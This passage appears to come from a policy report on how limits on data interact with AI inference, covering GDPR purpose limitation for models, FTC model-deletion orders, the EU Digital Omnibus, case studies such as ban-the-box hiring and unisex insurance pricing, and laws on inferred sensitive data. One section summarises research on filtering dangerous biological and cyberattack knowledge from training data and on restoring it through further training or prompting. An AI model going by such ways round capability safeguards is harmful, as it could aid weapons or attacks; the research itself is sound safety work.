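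In the notation used earlier, the insurer has bought *K*, the learned relation between voices and diagnoses, and its callers supply *X*. If the model contains no personal data about the patients, the GDPR doesn't restrict the model's sale, and the purpose the patients agreed to doesn't bind the insurer.

The GDPR applies again when the insurer runs the model on a caller. However, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that applicants have little choice but to consent, since the insurer may reject anyone who refuses. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a court might decide that this consent was not, but somebody would first have to discover the model and bring a case. The insurer could also build the model's output into a larger risk score without storing a diagnosis.

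Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose extending purpose limitation to models. Developers and buyers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone training a model would also have to prove the data's original purpose, even if the data had since been anonymised. Without this proof requirement, a hospital could sell an anonymised dataset to an insurer, which could then train its own model.

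To enforce this, they would require developers to assess how others might use a model, including in ways the developers did not intend. If any of these uses were high-risk, the developer would have to register the model in a public database and get an authority's approval before releasing it as open source, which would let anyone download and run it. The authority could instead require hosted access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets only approved users query it.

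The existing principle mainly protects the people in the training data. The proposed one would also protect the insurance applicants, whose data was never in that set. It would have taken *K* away from the insurer. A rule on the patients' data could not have done this once the hospital had an anonymous model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier note that the EU's AI Act regulates high-risk uses but does not treat the transfer of a model as a risk in itself.

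### Models without a single purpose

The proposal works much better for a model that predicts depression from speech than for one that can answer questions on almost any subject. A language model is trained on text that people wrote for many purposes, such as reviewing films or asking for help with a boiler. A developer who had to keep to those purposes could hardly train the model at all. But if the developer could declare the purpose to be "answering questions", estimating somebody's religion would be permitted.

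The law firm Cripps, in *Foreword and summary*, concludes that generative AI cannot meet purpose limitation in the conventional way, and recommends that companies explain what their systems can do. This would inform people but would not limit anything. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) is stricter. It responds to the complaint that developers cannot foresee every purpose by saying that they should choose purposes when they design a system, keep to them, and ask the people concerned for consent to any new one. A hospital could ask its patients, but a company that has copied text from millions of websites could not realistically contact everyone who wrote it.

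The best way to apply purpose limitation to a general model is to attach a purpose to each use rather than to the whole model, which is possible when the provider hosts the model and controls access. A hospital could obtain access for summarising patient notes, and an insurer for answering questions about its policies. The provider would have to refuse or cut off customers who used the model to estimate callers' mental health. This would limit who can use the model and for what, but it wouldn't settle whether the training was lawful.

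Purpose limitation works much less well for models that anyone can download. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would bind every user of an open model to its stated purpose, but outsiders can't easily see what a company does with a copy on its own computers. An insurer could prompt such a model for conclusions about people's health, as researchers did with volunteers' phone data, without buying anything from a hospital. The results might be less accurate than those from a model trained on patient data.

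### When the EU treats a model as anonymous

The GDPR applies to a model that contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model designed to imitate a particular person's voice, for example, is not anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must have an insignificant probability both that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set and that queries could produce such data, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means of obtaining the data that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

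The anonymity test concerns only the people whose data trained the model. A model that predicts depression could reveal nothing about the patients whose data trained it and still make inferences about every caller, so anonymity in this sense does not protect the callers. Differential privacy similarly left Mary exposed to the smoking study's finding.

Developers of large language models may find the test harder to pass. Claude Fable 5.2 has named authors from a single text, which suggests that it kept information about identifiable people. A regulator would still have to examine each model, since the EDPB requires a case-by-case decision.

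The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data and the developer uses it, regulators decide in each case how far the original violation affects the later use. If another company deploys it, regulators should ask whether that company checked where the data came from. That company could not, for instance, ignore a court's finding that the training was illegal.

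If the developer has made the model anonymous, however, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, so according to the EDPB the unlawful training should not affect later use. The law still covers any personal data that someone enters into the model. Regulators can also act against the developer for the training, with measures ranging from a fine to an order to erase the dataset or the model. They must consider whether the measure is proportionate, and may take into account that the developer could retrain the model without the unlawful data.

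The EDPB chose not to analyse the compatibility test in its opinion, though it said the test may be relevant. That leaves national regulators to decide when personal data collected for another purpose can lawfully be used to train models.

### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement.

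| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | It deceived Facebook users about the data that a personality app collected | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum, 2021 | It misled users of its photo app about face recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts | Those photos, and face-recognition models built with users' photos |
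| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Its Kurbo app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its pharmacies used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images and any algorithms built with them |

Deleting a model closes part of the gap that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe, because a company cannot give up the data and still keep what it learned from it. However, the United States has no general purpose-limitation rule. The FTC relied on laws against unfair or deceptive practices and, for Kurbo, on the children's privacy law. It would have had a harder case against a company that accurately described its plans to adult customers.

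The orders also came late. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in 2018, the year before its order. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said it had already launched a newer face-recognition model trained without its app users' photos, so it lost its older models but could stay in business. The FTC also has to rely heavily on a company's own account of what it has deleted, and other companies may already have copies. Rite Aid had to tell third parties to delete their images and algorithms, but it could only tell those it knew had them.

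None of these orders concerned a large general-purpose model. Deleting such a model because of a single unlawful dataset would also destroy what it had learned from all its other data. A regulator might well prefer a fine or partial retraining, particularly if thousands of businesses already used the model. The threat of deletion is therefore most credible against a narrow model built mostly from data the company should not have had.

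### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing several of these rules. Its Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's rules on cookies and data sharing. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that businesses are projected to save €5 billion by 2029.

One of the three proposed changes that matter most for inference would have narrowed the definition of personal data. A record would not necessarily have counted as personal for one company just because another could identify the person. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026), warns that large amounts of advertising data would have become formally non-personal. Purpose limitation would then no longer have applied to a company that drew inferences from that data.

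The other two changes concern AI directly. A discussion paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, describes a new Article 88c on developing and operating AI under the GDPR's "legitimate interest" ground. This ground lets a company process personal data without consent unless the person's interests and rights outweigh the company's. The Commission also proposed an exception for AI to the ban on processing sensitive data.

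From February 2026, governments opposed the new definition, but their position on AI training changed more. Agence Europe (2026) reported in April that a Council draft explicitly rejected Article 88c, which the EU's data protection authorities had supported on condition that it included safeguards. The June draft still left the article out and moved much of the Commission's reform into explanatory passages and future guidance, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

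On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed a position that keeps the existing definition of personal data but brings back the AI provision as Article 88bis. It also includes rules on pseudonymised data and would allow companies to train AI on sensitive data with safeguards. Rudl (2026) explains in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies could train on personal data without pseudonymising it if they had a legitimate interest, and people would keep a right to object.

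The Council's main argument is economic. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who presented the agreement, said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" while maintaining existing policy goals. White reports that the data protection authorities supported governments on the definition of personal data, fearing that the Commission's version would significantly narrow it.

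The campaign group noyb, led by Max Schrems, argues in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” for AI companies* (2026) that the AI provision would automatically treat AI companies' interests as overriding people's rights. According to noyb, companies could use decades-old chats and social media posts, including data about people who had never been their customers. The group says that the added safeguards merely refer to existing duties, and expects large American companies to benefit most because they hold the most data.

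The point about safeguards is strong, because repeating an existing duty adds no protection. The claim that companies could use old data with almost no limits is less certain. A legal ground for processing does not normally make an incompatible purpose compatible, so regulators and courts might still apply the test in Article 6(4). People would also keep their right to object, though ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes that right as largely theoretical once a developer has trained a model on their data. Objecting before training would be more useful, provided the person knew the training was planned.

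According to noyb, Germany supported the AI provision, but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Both could be right, since Germany also objected to the new rules on cookies.

The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Rudl expects an agreement in February 2027. Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin negotiating the final text only after that. Parliament already approved the separate changes to the AI Act in June 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records. For now, the GDPR's existing definition and compatibility test remain in force.

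## What happened when information was withheld

The effect of a data limit on decisions is easiest to measure when one known piece of information disappears on a known date. This has happened with criminal records in hiring, sex in insurance pricing and tracking data in online advertising. AI developers have also removed dangerous material from training data and tested what their models could still do. Some of these cases don't involve AI, but they show what people and companies do when they lose information they relied on.

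### Criminal records on job applications

American "ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask about convictions at the start of hiring but allow a background check later. The name refers to the tick-box on application forms that asks about convictions. Supporters expected the laws to help black men in particular, who are more likely than white men to have a record. Critics feared that employers who could not ask would use an applicant's race to guess whether they had a record.

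New Jersey and New York City both applied ban-the-box laws to private employers in 2015. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2016) sent almost 15,000 fictitious job applications to shops and restaurants there before and after the laws took effect. The applicants were men aged about 21 or 22. Each employer received applications in pairs, one with a typically black name and one with a typically white name, and Agan and Starr assigned felony convictions at random. Many of the employers had never asked about convictions, so Agan and Starr used them as a comparison group to separate the effect of the laws from seasonal changes in hiring.

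*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2018) found that employers that asked about criminal records called back applicants without a conviction 63% more often than applicants with one. These employers also called back white applicants 7% more often than similar black applicants. After they removed the question, that gap grew to 43%.

The working paper gives callback rates for each group at the employers that removed the question. Rates also rose by 1.3 percentage points at employers the laws did not affect, so the last column subtracts that rise.

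| Applicant | Before | After | Change in points, less the general rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, with a conviction | 8.8% | 15.0% | +4.9 |
| White, no conviction | 13.8% | 15.0% | −0.1 |
| Black, with a conviction | 8.4% | 11.0% | +1.3 |
| Black, no conviction | 12.7% | 11.0% | −3.0 |

Employers apparently treated white applicants as if none had a criminal record, and black applicants as if many did. White men with convictions gained the most, while black men without convictions could no longer show that they had no record.

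Employers' guesses about who had a record were also inaccurate. Agan and Starr used a national survey to compare men aged 18 to 25 without a college degree, and found that 29.4% of the black men and 24.7% of the white men had a conviction, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. A conviction lowered the callback rate by 5.2 points. If an employer's willingness to call falls in proportion to the chance of a record, accurate guesses would have widened the racial gap in callbacks by 0.047 × 5.2, or about 0.2 points. The gap widened by about 4 points.

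The same form gave employers a much better proxy for a conviction, which was whether an applicant had a high school diploma or a GED, a certificate for people who did not finish high school. In the survey, 43% of young men with a GED had a conviction, compared with 18% of those with a diploma. But employers gave the GED no significant weight, before or after the laws. A statistical model trained on conviction data would probably have used it.

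The experiment measured callbacks rather than jobs, and an applicant who gets a callback can still fail the later background check. It also covered only young men applying for low-paid work at large chains, and only about half of real applicants have a name that suggests their race. Agan and Starr applied the changes in the table to the conviction rates in the survey and estimated that callbacks would fall by 1.7 points for black men overall and rise by 1.1 points for white men.

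### Did fewer black men get jobs?

Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, studied how these laws affected employment itself. They used 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, a large monthly survey of American households, to compare places that adopted the laws at different times, focusing on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. After a law took effect, black men in this group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job. Hispanic men were 2.3 points less likely, although the evidence for this was weaker.

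Several details fit the idea that employers were guessing who had a criminal record. Older black men without degrees, who are less likely to have been in prison recently, became more likely to have a job. The losses were smaller where black people made up more of the population, perhaps because employers there could not easily avoid hiring them. They were larger when unemployment was high and employers could be choosy. But the survey does not record convictions, so Doleac and Hansen could not check whether the men who lost out had clean records.

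Later studies have cast doubt on the result. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, obtained almost the same estimate for 2004 to 2014. But they estimated a gain of about 2 points for young black men from 2014 to 2019, when many more laws covered private employers, and found no statistically significant effect over the whole period. They traced the early fall to laws that covered only state government jobs. Those laws seemed to cut black men's employment by 10 points, which is hard to believe because they affect so few jobs, so Kaestner and Wang suspect that the original finding was a fluke.

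*Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, corrects errors in how Doleac and Hansen had recorded the laws. With those corrections, their result still held in the Current Population Survey. The paper found no significant effect in the American Community Survey, which has a much larger sample and should detect an effect of that size more easily.

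Kaestner and Wang count seven studies of employment, including their own. Two found that the laws helped, three found no effect and two found harm. Some of the studies followed people with known convictions and others followed whole groups or neighbourhoods, so they do not all measure the same thing. An effect on a minority of men is also hard to detect in an average for everyone.

The callback experiment is good evidence that employers guessed from race, because applicants' names and records were assigned at random, but it is weaker evidence about how many people lost jobs. The two kinds of study may differ partly because the laws did not always withhold the information. Kaestner and Wang cite a 2016 survey of the Minneapolis–St Paul area in which 21% of businesses still had the question on their forms, and they note that an employer can easily look up a record in secret.

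Employers can also guess less when they get more information. Doleac and Hansen describe research by Abigail Wozniak, who found that black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests. Without a test, employers had apparently used race as a proxy for drug use, so testing let black applicants prove them wrong. Withholding information can therefore harm people when decision-makers will guess anyway, but this justifies collecting more data only if nothing else can stop the guessing.

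### Sex and the price of car insurance

European car insurers used to charge women less because women made fewer and smaller claims. In the Test-Achats case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ended the exception that had allowed this, and from 21 December 2012 insurers could no longer set different prices for men and women. Unlike the employers in New Jersey, they could not consider a customer's sex later. They could still use factors such as mileage and type of car, though *Test Achats*, a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons, warned that using something like shoe size as a stand-in for sex would be unlawful.

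The gap between men's and women's premiums narrowed quickly for young drivers in Britain. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22% after gender-based pricing* (2013) reports figures from the price comparison site MoneySupermarket for the first few weeks. Average premiums rose by £231 (22.1%) for women aged 17 to 19 and fell by £184 (11.2%) for men of the same age. These figures imply that women's premiums rose from about £1,045 to £1,276 and men's fell from about £1,643 to £1,459, so the gap shrank from nearly £600 to about £180.

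Another comparison site, GoCompare, found a much smaller change for young women. Its study of 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013, cited by Newcastle University (2016), showed that premiums fell by £146 overall and rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9. Because premiums were generally falling, averaging over a year could have masked an increase caused by the ruling. Neither site's figures show what young women would have paid without the ruling.

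Over a longer period the gap shrank but did not disappear. According to an article quoted by the economics blog The Dangerous Economist (2020), in late 2011 men paid 17% more than the average premium and women paid 20% less. Men therefore paid about 46% more than women. By 2018, men paid 5% more than the average.

### Whether other data stood in for sex

A gap between men's and women's premiums that remains after the ban could have two causes. Men may pay more because they drive further or choose more powerful cars. Or the insurer's formula may give those factors extra weight because they help to reveal who is male.

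Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) separated these causes in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, using about 37,700 policies that a German insurer held in 2011. They first estimated how the insurer's prices depended on sex, age, engine power, mileage and other factors. As a benchmark, they kept the weights on the other factors fixed and replaced each person's sex with the average for all customers. They then deleted sex and fitted the formula again, as they expected insurers to do, so that the other weights could change.

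An invented example shows why the two methods give different prices. Suppose a formula adds €100 for being male and €2 for each kilowatt of engine power, and men's cars average 80 kW while women's average 60 kW. The average man then pays €140 more than the average woman, including €40 for his car's extra power. The benchmark removes the €100 and leaves the €40. If the insurer instead deletes sex and refits the formula, the price per kilowatt will rise because men tend to own the more powerful cars. If it rises to €2.50, the gap is €50, so €10 of the €100 has returned through the charge for engine power.

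In a linear formula with one proxy, fitted by ordinary regression, the restored share has a simple form:

share of the direct sex effect restored = ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between sex and the proxy. Among the German insurer's customers aged 21 to 25, ρ for engine power was about 0.31 in size, so engine power alone would restore about 9% of the direct effect of sex. For customers aged 51 to 55, ρ was about 0.15 and the share only 2%. An insurer using several proxies together could restore more, but many of them would overlap.

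Aseervatham and colleagues found the same pattern in the full formula. For most ages, deleting sex gave prices very close to the benchmark. The proxies mattered for young and old drivers, most of all for young women, and an insurer could easily strengthen the effect by adjusting its formula. The study simulated the ban using pre-ban prices, so it does not show what insurers did in 2013 or what new data they collected.

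People in the industry disagreed about one likely proxy, the driver's job. Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* reports that insurers seemed to give more weight to factors such as occupation after the ban, according to an AA index of premiums. Fitch, a credit rating agency, replied that a job is a valid guide to how someone drives, and cited a 2011 survey suggesting that insurers had not used it as a proxy. But insurers could still use sex itself in 2011, so they had no reason to look for a proxy.

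Men still receive higher quotes on average. In Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, the head of the comparison site Quotezone attributes this to differences in occupation, mileage, claims and convictions. That may well be right, since the German data also showed men and women driving different cars. Confirming it would require repeating the comparison with insurers' current formulas and knowing each customer's sex.

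Withholding a fact from insurers can also change who buys a policy. Some Germans can leave public health insurance for a private insurer if they meet certain conditions. Women have higher healthcare costs on average, so charging both sexes the same price makes private cover a better deal for them. *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection* (Huang and Salm, 2018) found that banning gender-based pricing made women more likely to switch to private insurance, relative to men. The effect was strongest among self-employed people and those in small part-time jobs. Private insurers could no longer use price to attract mainly customers with lower healthcare costs. Part of the ban's effect therefore came through customers' choices and did not depend on how well insurers could guess anyone's sex.

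### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused. Meta still knew what they did on its own services, such as Facebook and Instagram, but it lost much of its information about what they bought elsewhere after seeing an advert. It had used that information to choose who should see adverts and to tell advertisers how well the adverts worked.

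In February 2022 Meta's chief financial officer, David Wehner, estimated that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue that year. Meta had campaigned against the prompt, so it had an interest in emphasising the harm, but it also had a duty not to mislead its investors.

*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024), an independent study of online retailers before and after the change, found losses among advertisers too. The share of people who clicked on adverts that Meta had optimised for purchases fell by about 37%, and retailers that had relied heavily on Meta lost revenue compared with those that had not.

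In an earlier experiment, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (2022), Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues compared adverts delivered with and without outside data for more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. The median cost of gaining one extra customer was $43.88 with the data and would rise 37% to $60.19 without it. Small advertisers appeared to suffer more than large ones. The experiment was not fully independent, because it used Meta's systems and one of the researchers worked at Meta. It also removed outside data altogether, whereas Apple's prompt affected only iPhone users who refused tracking.

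Meta tried to replace the missing data with statistical estimates. In September 2021 it told advertisers that it was failing to report about 15% of the purchases its adverts led to on websites visited from Apple devices. The following month its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said Meta expected to correct more than half of that shortfall by the end of the year. Meta can estimate how many sales an advert produced well without knowing which people bought something.

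It is less clear how far Meta also recovered its ability to choose the right people to show adverts to. Its revenue fell slightly in 2022, from about $118 billion to $117 billion, then rose to $135 billion in 2023, and executives gave AI much of the credit. But Meta showed 28% more adverts in 2023 while its average price per advert fell 9%, so much of the growth came from the extra adverts. Demand from Chinese retailers also helped. Meta's business survived the loss of data, but the revenue figures don't show how much of that data its models replaced.

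### Travellers who disappeared from view

The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and led many websites to ask visitors for consent to tracking. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) used data from a company that tracked visitors across many online travel sites, and compared the EU with countries outside it over the same months. The number of consumers the company could observe fell by 12.5%.

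The company could track the people who remained for about 8% longer. Aridor, Che and Salz think this happened because people who cared about privacy had previously protected themselves by deleting cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. Suppose a woman visits a travel site four times and deletes her cookies after each visit. The company records four different people who each visit once. If she refuses tracking instead, all four records disappear, leaving those of people the company can follow from one visit to the next.

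This also means that 12.5% is a count of apparent consumers, and the share of actual people who refused was probably smaller.

The company used machine learning to predict whether a visitor would buy something, and its predictions did not get significantly worse. Advertisers also paid more on average for each remaining consumer, which offset much of the lost revenue. The company could therefore still infer nearly as much about people who stayed in its data, but it lost nearly everything about the browsing of people who refused, because it had no history from which to score them individually.

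The study covers only one company over a few months. It does not show whether sites could find another way to recognise the people who refused, or whether predictions would remain accurate if most people refused instead of a minority.

### Dangerous knowledge and training data

AI developers sometimes remove material from a model's training data so that the model cannot help with tasks such as making biological weapons. They are trying to reduce *K*, what the model knows from training. The missing information concerns a subject rather than a person, but it raises much the same question of whether a model can use the remaining data to work out what was removed.

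In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove text on topics that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used the remaining data to train several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). These models did little better than guessing on questions about the filtered topics, and their other abilities did not measurably suffer.

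The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by methods that developers apply after training. But the filtered models could still understand and use the missing information when the researchers put it into the prompt, as a search tool would. The models were small, and a much larger one might work out more from the data left after filtering.

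Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested that kind of reconstruction in *Connecting the Dots*. In one experiment, they trained a model on documents that gave the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. The trained model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people eat there, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

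The hidden fact in this experiment was simple, and the researchers had deliberately supplied many precise clues to it. The models were unreliable at inferring hidden facts, especially when the models were smaller or the facts more complicated. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. GPT-4 did better, so newer models may well do better again. But assembling a working procedure for a weapon from scattered hints is much harder than naming a capital city from its distance to other places.

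Filtering worked far less well on hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's report that month, this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept about five sixths of the improvement. But the filter also doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter if an attack needs many steps to succeed.

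Biology and hacking probably differ because hacking relies on skills a developer wants to keep. A model that can read code and find a bug in it has most of what it needs to exploit the bug, even if it has never read about an attack. Weapons biology depends more on specific facts, and a filter can remove many of these without harming the rest of the model. But the models in the two tests also differed greatly in size and ability, which could explain some or all of the difference in results.

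### When substitutes worked and who paid for the mistakes

| What was withheld | Main substitute | How well it worked | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Race, guessed from a name | Badly, but employers used it | Black applicants without a record |
| Driver's sex | Car, mileage and other risk factors | Weakly at most ages, better for the young and old | Mainly young women, who lost a discount |
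| Purchases outside Meta's apps | Meta's own data and statistical estimates | Partly | Advertisers, especially small ones, and Meta |
| Browsing by people who refused tracking | Other people's histories | Well for those who stayed, hardly at all for those who left | The tracking company and its advertisers |
| Text on biological weapons | Information supplied in the prompt | Weakly without it, much better with it | Probably some legitimate researchers |
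| Text on cyberattacks | General programming skill | Well | Potential victims of attacks |

Permitted data substituted best for withheld data when the two contained nearly the same information, as with hacking and programming. It substituted worst when a restriction removed a whole source, such as a person's browsing history or almost all the text on a subject. A person's sex is somewhere in between, because an insurer can learn only a little about it from each of many separate facts.

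Hiring does not fit this pattern. Employers relied on race to guess which applicants had criminal records, although it was a poor guide in this group, and did not use the GED, which was a better one. An employer who wrongly rejects somebody can choose another applicant and may never discover the mistake. Meta lost money when its guesses were wrong, so it had a strong reason to find and correct its mistakes. Better AI will therefore not necessarily reduce errors that harm other people.

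## Laws that regulate inferences

When ban-the-box laws stopped employers from asking about convictions, employers guessed instead, and the laws did not regulate those guesses. Other laws regulate inferences directly. Some give an inferred fact the same protection as a collected one, some require an organisation to justify an inference before relying on it, and some forbid particular inferences. A company cannot avoid such a law just by finding a new source of data, but legislators have to define what counts as an inference, which has proved difficult.

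### When ordinary data counts as sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The article refers to data "revealing" someone's ethnic origin, politics or religion, but to data "concerning" their health or sexual orientation. A company could therefore argue that a record of a lotion purchase does not concern the buyer's health, even if it reveals a pregnancy.

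The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that kind of argument in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission to publish the declarations online with the name of each person's spouse or partner. A partner's name often shows whether somebody is in a same-sex relationship, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The judges accepted that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link than "revealing". They still applied the same test to both words, because the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" something about a person's health, and because a narrower reading would weaken the protection. Publishing the partner's name therefore counted as processing sensitive data.

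The following year the court applied this reasoning to online tracking. Meta was collecting data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linking it to their accounts. Some of those sites concerned sensitive subjects, the way a gay dating site or a political party's website does. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the court ruled that linking such visits to an account counts as processing sensitive data if it can reveal a protected trait of the user or anyone else. This applies even if the information is wrong or Meta wasn't trying to obtain it.

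A German dispute tested how certain the inference has to be. A pharmacy sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued it for processing health data without explicit consent. People often buy such medicines to keep at home or give to someone else. According to HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the court, therefore proposed a narrower test in which an order would count as health data only if it supported a conclusion about the customer's health with a certain degree of certainty.

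The court went further in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), holding that a customer's name, address and order are health data because someone could connect the medicine to its usual use, and that use to a person. It was enough that the medicine was probably for the customer. The court also said a loyalty scheme could help a seller infer things about the health of someone other than the buyer.

The pharmacy can still sell its medicines if it obtains explicit consent or qualifies for the healthcare exception. But these rulings put duties on companies that never asked for sensitive information. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis, in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, warns that deleting the sensitive fields from a database may not be enough, and that a company must also check whether its system uses proxies for them.

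It is less clear whether the rulings cover purchase data like Target's lotion sales. A medicine has a known use, but Target had to train a model to connect groceries with pregnancy. The court's test covers data that can reveal a person's health through "collation or deduction", which seems broad enough to include inferences made by a statistical model. However, none of these cases involved one.

A July 2026 ruling, *NADA Austria and Others* (2026), suggests a limit. The case concerned the online publication of the names of athletes who had broken anti-doping rules. MLex's *Publishing doping data complies with data rules if proportionate, EU court says* (2026) reports that the court did not consider such data to be health data in every case. The Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht concludes in its *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) that context is decisive. It advises publishers to leave out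 the name of the banned substance and to consider whether an average reader could make "logical connections" between the notice and other public information.

That standard suits a notice written for human readers. A company with a trained model can make connections that an average reader would not, so applying the same standard to its records would leave many AI inferences without extra protection.

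### State laws on inferred facts

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 lists inferences as personal information if a business draws them to build a profile of a consumer's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. In March 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded in a formal opinion that consumers could ask to see these inferences, even if the business had generated them itself or drawn them from public records. Examples of such inferences included "married", "homeowner" and "likely voter". A business that worked out a customer's full postal code to deliver a parcel would not be building a profile, so that inference would not count as personal information under this provision.

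The opinion helps people find out about inferences but gives them much less power to stop them. Holder (2020), in *What We Don't Know They Know*, had already pointed out that the Act limits some rights, including the right to deletion, to information that a business collected from the consumer. A Californian can therefore learn that a shop has labelled her as pregnant and ask it to correct the label if it is wrong, but she may be unable to make the shop delete a correct label.

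Colorado's privacy rules, in force since July 2023, are stricter. A company generally needs consent to process "sensitive data inferences", which it uses to indicate traits such as religion, health or sexual orientation. In an article for the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey gives the example of using GPS data from a visit to a mosque to deduce someone's religion.

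For people over 13, a company can do without consent if it meets all of these conditions:

- The purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer.
- The company deletes the inference and the data behind it within 24 hours.
- It does not share either of them.
- It uses them only for the purpose it disclosed.

The shop in the earlier example, which deleted its receipts every month but kept updating a pregnancy score, would fail the second condition.

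Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. The state attorney general's guidance uses Target's case as an example, without naming the company. A record of someone buying toiletries is not ordinarily health data, but a "pregnancy prediction score" based on purchases is.

These laws work best when the company knows whom the inference concerns. Dickey imagines a smart home assistant that notices a user's spouse coming home late every night and begins recommending supplements for insomnia. The spouse may have no account, and the company may not know who they are. In that case, the company can't ask the spouse for consent, and the spouse has no reason to ask what the company has inferred.

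### Solove's dilemma

Solove argued in October 2026 that privacy laws are "in a bind" whether or not they recognise inferences. If a law protects all data that could reveal a sensitive trait, it will eventually protect almost all data. If it protects only data that states the trait, a company can avoid the law by inferring the trait from other data.

In an earlier article, *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) concluded that most organisations were processing "a vast amount of data in violation of the laws", because many laws already treat data as sensitive if it gives rise to sensitive inferences. If a rule is so broad that nearly everyone breaks it, regulators can enforce it only selectively, and companies have little reason to take more care with a medical file than with a grocery receipt.

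The evidence on current models makes this worry more serious. Under a test based on what data could reveal, many conversations in the chat-log study would be sensitive even without users' explicit statements about themselves. The category of sensitive data would also grow with each new model. A shop's old receipts could become sensitive because a developer released a better model, and the shop would have no sure way of knowing when that had happened.

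Broad protection also restricts uses that have little to do with profiling. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which film pedestrians near hospitals and places of worship and may need to recognise a wheelchair. The think tank's members would benefit from looser rules, but the cars do have no practical way to ask every passer-by for explicit consent.

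The other option in the dilemma, protecting only stated traits, raises the substitution claim again, that models can infer the missing data. The European Commission considered moving partway towards this option. A leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus would have limited most of the extra protection to data that directly reveals a trait, but the Commission dropped that change before publishing its proposal.

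### Ways to narrow the category

Solove's dilemma is hardest to avoid when a law has to classify data before anyone uses it. A law could instead apply extra protection only once a company has inferred a sensitive trait, or only if the company intended to learn that trait or was likely to be right about it. The table applies these tests to three things a shop might hold. The third is a general score that predicts who will respond to an offer and happens to be much higher for pregnant customers.

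| Test for extra protection | Receipts kept for refunds | Pregnancy score | General score that tracks pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the data reveal the trait? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has the shop inferred the trait? | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Did the shop intend to learn the trait? | No | Yes | No |
| Is the inference likely to be right? | Depends on the purchases | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

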